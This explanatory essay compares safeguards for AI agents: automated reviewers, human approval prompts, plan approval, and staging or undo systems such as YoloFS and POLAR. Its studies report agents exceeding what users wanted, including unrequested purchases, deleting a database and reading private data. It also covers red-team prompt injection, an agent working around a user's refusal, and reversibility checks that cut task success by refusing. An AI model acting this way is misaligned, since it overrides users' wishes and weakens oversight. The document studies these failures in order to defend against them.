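The reviewer is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It first makes a quick choice to allow or block the action, with a bias towards blocking. If it chooses to block, it reasons about the action before making a final decision.

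On 10,000 real actions by agents that the company's staff were using, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. It also can't show whether people or the reviewer would do better, because people helped choose the cases.

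In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that users' requests are too imprecise for a model to judge actions against. Anthropic accepts that the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully.

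Because dangerous actions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms means most blocks are mistaken. Suppose one reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 400 of the others, so roughly five blocks in six would be errors. This is tolerable because most blocks don't halt the work. The software tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent usually finds another way. Control passes to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

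Outside firms have tested later versions of the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks on it, and the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average with the reviewer off, so that result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

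### Eighteen actions in an ordinary day

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

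One group approved or refused every action. A second group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For the third group, a model reviewed each action first.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
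| A model first, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's rules, then the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, requiring approval for every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than rules (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group with the model blocked 14.5 points more than the group with rules, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

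The model in this study never blocked an action. It let eight through and sent ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach, and users approved 46 per cent of those seven. The 53.9 per cent therefore measures how people did with fewer prompts, not how a reviewer that can refuse would do. If the model had refused everything it sent to the user, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. With only 18 decisions, both figures are weak evidence of how such a model would do in general.

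The rules did badly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach reached them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those 199 requests. "Allow" rules let through only 15 cases of overreach, while "never" rules blocked 31. In this simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, but just 10 of the 35 people in the group chose one. Participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so keeping their options open was reasonable.

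It is harder to explain why people who had set rules approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, when people who answered every prompt approved only 40 per cent. The rules may have made them feel protected. But they got prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask", so they may have been more open to those actions. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, but this doesn't explain the gap, which was slightly larger among the people assigned at random.

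Programmers who write rules seem to make the opposite error, allowing too much. As of June 2026, half the active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's agent had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any command, and that another 43 per cent had rules with practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users presumably wrote broad rules because those remove the most prompts.

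### Why people did better with the assistant

Yan's participants blocked 60 per cent of overreach when they answered every prompt, while Anthropic's testers blocked 14 per cent of dangerous commands. The two jobs were very different, however. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts, while many of the testers answered dozens. Yan's participants also read plain English descriptions that included the amount, recipient or data involved, and they needed no training to understand what it means to buy a lounge pass or tell the public that they are away from home.

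They also had more to find, because seven of their 18 prompts were for overreach. A person who had just refused one had good reason to read the next. The testers had only one bad command to find in a whole session, which is closer to real work.

The two experiments also counted different things as failures. Approving a command that would wreck a system is an error, but someone who approves $12 of travel insurance that they didn't ask for may just want the insurance. Calling the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, and 30 of the 34 people who answered every prompt approved it. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 per cent of the overreaching actions.

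Having fewer prompts was not enough to improve people's answers. The group with the model spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for people who answered all 18, and they blocked no more of the overreach. (They also had a harder set, since the model had already removed eight of the harmless actions.)

What the prompt shows matters more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them in breach of the user's original instructions. Each person used one of four prompts:

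- With a short description of the action, people approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action as well, they approved 43 per cent.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done, they approved 33 per cent.
- With the same facts arranged around a statement of what the action would bring about, they approved 24 per cent.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from the last step, which only rearranged those facts, may have been due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86 per cent instead of 92.

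The best prompt took about 33 seconds to answer and the plainest about 16. At 200 prompts a day, answering the best one would take nearly two hours. A prompt this informative is practical only if something else has already handled most of the actions.

### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, about 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of having an agent.

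About 77 per cent of them look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent look harder at requests they weren't expecting. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it should have helped the testers notice the planted command. It may have failed because people have to read a request to find out that it is unusual.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful than others when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among other developers it was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers can inspect finished code line by line, but they have to judge an action before it happens,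 and its effects may never appear in the code.

Knowing about the dangers didn't make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, so it isn't fully explained by heavy users hearing more stories and getting more prompts, as they may do. Warning people about approval fatigue is therefore unlikely to cure it.

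Both surveys rely on self-reports, and respondents probably pay less attention than they say. However, approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is not a fault.

### Approving plans instead of steps

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions.

Those rejections show that people read plans and disagree with them. Many are probably requests for a different approach or a smaller change, so they don't mean that people catch 13 times as many dangers in plans. A plan arrives once, while the user is thinking about the task, and describes the work in the user's own terms. A prompt to approve a single command interrupts them later, when they may be doing something else.

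Reviewing a plan also suits the errors that developers most often step in to correct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it has changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before they begin.

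Anthropic gives an example in which a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent takes this to include branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the agent first showed the user a plan with the line "delete the old branches from the server", the user could catch the misunderstanding before any harm was done. This is a mistake rather than a slip, and the plan helps because it reveals how the agent interpreted the request.

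A plan can't cover what the agent does when something goes wrong. No plan would have included the deletion of PocketOS's database, which the agent improvised, so someone or something still has to check for departures from the plan.

Approving each step separately has the opposite weakness, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent builds the report from the full invoice data and, several steps later, asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. Everything in that request looks right, because the user does want the auditor to receive a report and the mistake was in the data the agent used earlier.

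Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to detect such cases. It records which data each file came from and checks this against the user's instructions. In their tests, it caught 89 per cent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43 to 5 per cent.

Users can also approve the work at several points along the way. Intermediate checks saved time in the 2025 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, and Salerno and colleagues note that participants also preferred them to a single check at the end. Each check covers enough work to be meaningful to the user, and there are far fewer checks than tool calls.

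Refusing a step is ambiguous in a way that refusing a plan isn't, because "no" to one command may mean "not like that" or "don't do this at all". One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the job another way. He couldn't tell whether the new way respected the limits he had in mind. Agents are supposed to look for alternatives, and users often want them to, but Salerno and colleagues think the prompt should let people say which kind of refusal they mean.

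### Dividing up the decisions

Approval rules can vary by action. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents carry out low-risk actions freely, ask about risky ones, and never take certain others. An automated reviewer makes this division much less disruptive for the user. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, if every blocked action went to the developer for a decision, a developer whose agent takes 200 actions a day would get about one unnecessary prompt a day and could spend half a minute on it.

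But passing a blocked action to a person also gives them a chance to let it through. If the reviewer flags 83 per cent of unwanted actions and the person refuses only 54 per cent of those, as in Yan's study, the two together stop

0.83 × 0.54 ≈ 0.45,

or about 45 per cent. A reviewer that refuses outright would stop nearly twice as many. The figures come from very different tasks, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how much depends on whether the software blocks or asks.

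Asking makes sense when the answer depends on what the user wants, as with the travel insurance. A fixed block is better when almost no exception could be right. Strom wanted hospitals to keep their hardest alerts for prescriptions that nobody should write. Anthropic's reviewer is likewise designed never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

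Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' results suggest that such a review would be of very little use after 50 routine prompts. It is more likely to help if the reviewer, or a system that keeps changes separate until someone accepts them, has spared the user those prompts.

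## Letting agents work where changes can be taken back

To answer a permission prompt, a person has to predict what a command will do. It is often easier to look at what the command did. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting an AI agent act, then having a person check the result and undo it if it is wrong. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accept that with an audit report, how somebody reached the result may matter more.

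The Raskins' argument applies to agents only where people can take the agent's changes back. Software can stage the changes, keeping them apart from the real system until someone accepts them, or it can apply them immediately and record how to reverse them. Either way, the agent works without prompts while its changes can be taken back, and a person decides only when a change is about to pass that point.

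GoEx, a prototype by Patil and colleagues, has two ways to take back an agent's changes to a database. The first is to hold a transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it, which guarantees that cancelling works but slows the database down. The second is to have a language model write another command that reverses the original. The reversal may be wrong, so GoEx first tests both commands on a small imitation of the database. For web services, it records whether each reversal worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once", though even one failure could be too many if the action was a large payment. If an action can't be reversed, GoEx limits the agent's access, for example by letting it read email but not send it. The paper describes this design but doesn't test how often the reversals work.

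### A file system that waits for the user

YoloFS is a more complete system, but it covers only files. Zhong and colleagues built it after studying reports of lost files. It sits between the agent and the computer's real files. The agent sees its usual folders, but YoloFS stores every change separately.

Suppose an agent builds a program that depends on a package an attacker has tampered with. During the build, the package's script tries to read the user's SSH key (a secret file for logging in to other computers) and alters a settings file. In the example that Zhong and colleagues give, the session goes like this:

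1. The agent starts the build without a prompt, because YoloFS can reverse any change to a file.
2. The script tries to read the key. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user about that file. The user refuses.
3. The script alters the settings file. YoloFS stages the change, so the real file stays as it was.
4. When the build ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed and which access the user refused.
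5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries a different package.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

Users can turn an answer into a lasting rule as they go, so they don't have to foresee everything the agent will need. Each rule applies to a file or folder, whichever command the agent uses. Rules about commands are easier to get around, because an agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. The agent can't commit its own changes or alter the rules, so these limits hold even if it forgets its instructions, as Summer Yue's agent did.

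An agent that returns to a snapshot also needs to remember why it went back, or it may make the same error again, but if it remembers everything, it may look for files that no longer exist. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores both the environment and the agent's recent history, and carries over only separate notes on what the agent learned. Undo can improve an agent's performance as well as its safety. On three sets of long tasks, this method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

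### Eleven harmful commands and 112 ordinary tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 11 small projects. In each, they asked the agent to run a routine command that did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a code checker deleted the code. Some commands were scripts the agent could read, and others were compiled programs.

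With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. The real files were safe in all 11, because nobody had committed anything. Without YoloFS, the same agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in one. OpenAI's agent, Codex, asked the user every time, but its prompts showed the command without the hidden effects.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and treated them as part of the job. One script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and two commands overwrote settings files. A person who trusted the command could easily do the same, but no people reviewed the changes in the tests. With only 11 tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 94 per cent. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, so a missing file was easy to spot.

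The other test covered 112 ordinary tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average number of times the agent had to wait for the user.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interactions per task | Interactions per task inside the project folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
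| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of interactions for Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Codex needed equally few interactions because it works freely inside a sandbox and asks only when a command has to run outside it. But this kind of sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it.

The comparison with Claude Code alone favors YoloFS more than it appears to. Zhong and colleagues told every agent to use shell commands, and Claude Code asks permission for most of those, though it can read project files with its own tools without asking. They also counted only the interactions an agent needed to continue, which excludes the final commit. If the user committed after every task, YoloFS would need 1.4 interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. The two would be equal at two tasks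 per commit, and YoloFS would need fewer interactions at three or more.

A program answered every prompt by allowing access, so the test measured how often YoloFS prompts for permission, but not whether people would answer well.

### The commit is still a confirmation

The request to commit works like a confirmation dialog, and someone who has committed 50 sessions without finding anything wrong will probably stop reading the list.

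Still, this confirmation avoids much of what Norman disliked about the usual kind. It appears after the work is done, so it can show people something they didn't know, such as that a formatter deleted two documents. It also appears once per session instead of once per command, which should slow habituation.

Those advantages depend on a list of changes that people can read. In one speed test, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files at the end of a session. Nobody could check that many, so the list would have to start with the ones most likely to matter, such as deletions and any changes outside the project. Keeping the old files for a few weeks after the commit would also help people who notice an error late.

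### What checkpoints leave out

Many programmers already have a simpler form of undo. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user request, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The agent edits the real files directly instead of staging its changes first.

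Anthropic lists several things that going back to a checkpoint doesn't normally restore:

- files that a shell command changed, moved or deleted;
- edits by most subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts;
- changes that the user or another session made, unless they happen to be in the same files;
- files that are links to other files.

The gap for shell commands is the most serious, because agents often delete files that way. In all 11 harmful tasks, the damage came from a command the agent ran, so these checkpoints would probably have restored none of it.

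Other products have similar limits. Anthropic's *file checkpointing*, a feature for developers building their own agents, doesn't track changes made by shell commands, and neither does CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*. Kiro keeps checkpoints only for the current session and doesn't track files outside the working folder. Yet 42 per cent of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues examined involved files or secrets outside the project.

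Checkpoints work in some places and not in others, like the undo command that Garfinkel complained about in Word. A programmer may discover the gaps only after letting the agent work unsupervised. Anthropic advises people to keep using Git as well.

### Looking for a way back before acting

An agent that books travel or changes customers' accounts often has to compensate for an error instead of restoring a file. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to agents, so that when one step fails, the system compensates for the earlier ones.

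SagaLLM keeps the record of completed steps outside the language model. This matters because an agent that loses track of what it has done can't reliably cancel it. In one of the paper's tests, several models had to revise a plan for getting guests to a wedding after a 1 p.m. traffic alert. In the original plan, a driver called Pat had reached the airport by 12:40, but one model's new plan had Pat setting out for the airport after 1 p.m. The tests gave planning puzzles to models from early 2025, so they don't show how well SagaLLM would cancel real bookings.

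*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes STRATUS, a system for repairing faults in cloud services. STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's actions and uses a measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep or reverse each group of them, so people don't have to notice errors that show up in the measure. This suits an outage, where software can count failed requests, but there is no such measure for a tactless email to a customer.

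Kang and colleagues built POLAR, which checks whether an agent's action can be undone before the agent takes it. A person first lists which actions can reverse which others. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches for a series of steps that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The series gets the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.8.

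Suppose an agent wants to book a hotel and a flight together. Cancelling the hotel scores 0.95, but cancelling the flight incurs a fee and scores 0.7. POLAR gives the pair the lower score, 0.7, and blocks the booking. An average would give 0.825 and allow it. Using the minimum prevents several easy reversals from offsetting a difficult one.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On shop tasks, the score of one of the strongest models fell from 0.38 to 0.17. A likely reason is that customers often want things that are hard to reverse, and an agent that refuses can't help them. The scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so they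 can't show whether the lost tasks were worth it. But the results suggest that when an action can't be undone, it is better for an agent to ask than to refuse. POLAR has a setting that asks, but Kang and colleagues have verified comparative results only for the setting that refuses.

Research on agents seldom deals with recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found that 27 (6 per cent) offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information was corrupted, or what resources it took. The survey didn't cover all the research, and many of the works are about memory and had no need for rollback. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on recovery, so they were more likely to overstate its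 share than to understate it.

### Actions with outside effects

The main objection to all these systems is that agents do much of their useful work in the outside world. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends staging to cover some of that work. The software makes file changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either sends or discards what is in the outbox.

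In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a chat message for the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message could reveal something derived from the key. Cordon waits until the end, so it can trace where the message came from before anyone receives it.

Cordon stopped all 45 test workflows that would otherwise have ended in a violation, while checks adapted from existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues adapted those checks themselves, so an independent comparison might find a smaller gap. Once Cordon releases a message, the sender cannot take it back and can only compensate for it.

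An outbox also can't hold an action if the agent needs to see the result. An agent that asks a supplier for a price has to send the question to get an answer. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in repairs to live systems, where the agent has to apply a change to find out whether it worked. In these cases, someone has to approve the action beforehand or accept the risk.

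### Other people's work

Staging a task for an hour protects the real system from the agent, but the real system may change during that hour. Lyu and colleagues give an example with two agents working directly on a live system. One was repairing programs that ran a faulty version of some software. The other was preparing a trial copy of one of those programs, but it read the program's version before the repair and built the copy from the faulty version. The first agent had already listed the programs to fix, so it missed the copy. Both agents reported success, and the faulty copy was ready to receive customers at the next release.

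The agents changed different things, so a check for conflicting edits would find nothing here. The error came from relying on out-of-date information. In ten test workloads designed to produce such conflicts, uncoordinated agents got the right result in only 13 per cent of trials.

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent redoes the steps that depended on it. CoAgent also undoes changes made in the wrong order, using undo steps registered in advance for each tool. This brought correctness to within 5 per cent of running the agents one at a time, and the work finished 1.4 times as fast.

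Agents sometimes change the same thing. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which four agents wrote to one shared item at the same time and overwrote each other's work without warning in all 20 trials.

Undoing one agent's work also mustn't remove anyone else's. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier and attaching it to every change the task makes in any system. An undo command could then find that task's changes and leave the rest alone. This is still a proposal, and every service the agent uses would have to support it. It also wouldn't settle what to do when a colleague has built on the agent's change. In that case, Waghmare and Sufi found that the safest undo methods stopped and changed nothing.

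### Harm before anyone looks

When a system records changes but doesn't stage them, an error takes effect immediately. If an agent changes the price of a lamp in an online shop from $90 to $9, undo restores the price but doesn't cancel orders placed in the meantime. Staging prevents this, because customers don't see the new price until someone commits it.

Staging can't prevent harm that happens through reading. YoloFS lets programs read most files in the project without asking, and it doesn't control network connections, so a malicious script could send the project's code to an attacker before the user reviews anything. YoloFS has a better chance of protecting secrets outside the project, because it asks before a program reads them. That might have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted with an access token it had found on the user's computer, but only if the token was in a file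 that YoloFS asks about and the user had refused.

Easy undo may also make agents and people careless. Some agents act on incomplete information more readily when an action is reversible, and people in O'Hara and Payne's puzzle experiment planned less when undo was easy. Inside a staging area, extra errors do little harm, because the agent can throw away a bad attempt and start again. But more of them may reach the final review, while the user pays less attention to it.

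Suppose two sessions in 100 end with a harmful change still staged, and users catch half of these changes. One gets through. If staging leads agents to take more risks, so that four sessions in 100 end this way, and users who trust the system catch only a quarter of the changes, three get through. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how often harmful changes remain staged or how often users catch them, so the claim that staging makes agents safer for people in daily use is plausible but untested.

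### Five actions in one afternoon

Suppose a small shop learns that one batch of its lamps can overheat and asks an agent to handle the recall. The agent has to edit a draft of the recall notice, delete a duplicate customer record, refund a customer $40, publish the notice as a file on the shop's website, and email the 300 customers who bought the lamps.

| Action | Safeguard | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
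| Edit the draft | Act, with undo | Nobody outside has seen it, and the old version is easy to restore |
| Delete the record | Act, with undo | The database only marks it as deleted and can restore it for 45 days |
| Issue the refund | Delay until 6 p.m. | Money is hard to get back, and the customer loses little by waiting |
| Publish the file | Ask a person | Visitors may copy it or act on it before the shop can correct it |
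| Email the customers | Ask a person | Nobody can make 300 people unread a message |

Whether the agent should ask before deleting a customer's record depends on how the shop set up its database. The agent's account must not be able to erase records permanently. If deletion is immediate and permanent, the agent should ask first and show a detail that would expose a mistake, such as the date of the customer's last order.

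The agent puts each refund payment in a queue, and at 4 p.m. the manager gets a list of the day's refunds and can cancel any of them. Reading one list takes less attention than answering a prompt for every refund. A refund of $4,000 should wait for the manager's approval, because the shop can't afford to lose that much if nobody reads the list.

A delay works for the refund but would be a poor choice for the email. The lamps are dangerous, so customers need the warning quickly, and the message might go unchecked during the delay. Asking the manager, if available, is faster and safer.

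The manager can approve the file and the email together, since the email links to the file. The prompt should show the final text of both, the number of recipients and how the agent chose them, for example "300 customers who bought lamps from batch 12". If the faulty batch was 21, the manager might notice the error. The agent should publish the file and check that the link works before it sends the email.

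This prompt is worth the manager's time. Suppose a wrong email would waste two minutes for each recipient, or ten hours in all. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an error and the manager would catch 40 per cent of errors, reading the prompt saves an average of 144 seconds, while the most informative prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested took about 33 seconds to answer. The calculation leaves out the more serious harm that customers with the dangerous lamps would keep using them.
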